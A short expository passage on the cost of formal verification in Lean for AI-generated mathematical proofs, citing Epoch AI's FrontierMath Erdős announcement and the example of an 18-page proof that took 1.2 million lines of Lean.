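Lean makes checking cheap but can make the attempts much more expensive. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives the example of OpenAI's earlier disproof of Erdős's unit distance conjecture. The written proof took 18 pages, while the Lean version took 1.2 million lines of code, mainly because it had to derive a deep theorem that the written proof could cite. A model with a $300 budget might find the right argument and run out of money while formalising it. Mathematicians who want to understand the ideas still have to read the proofs that pass, but in this experiment they had five solved problems to study and no failed proofs to sort through.
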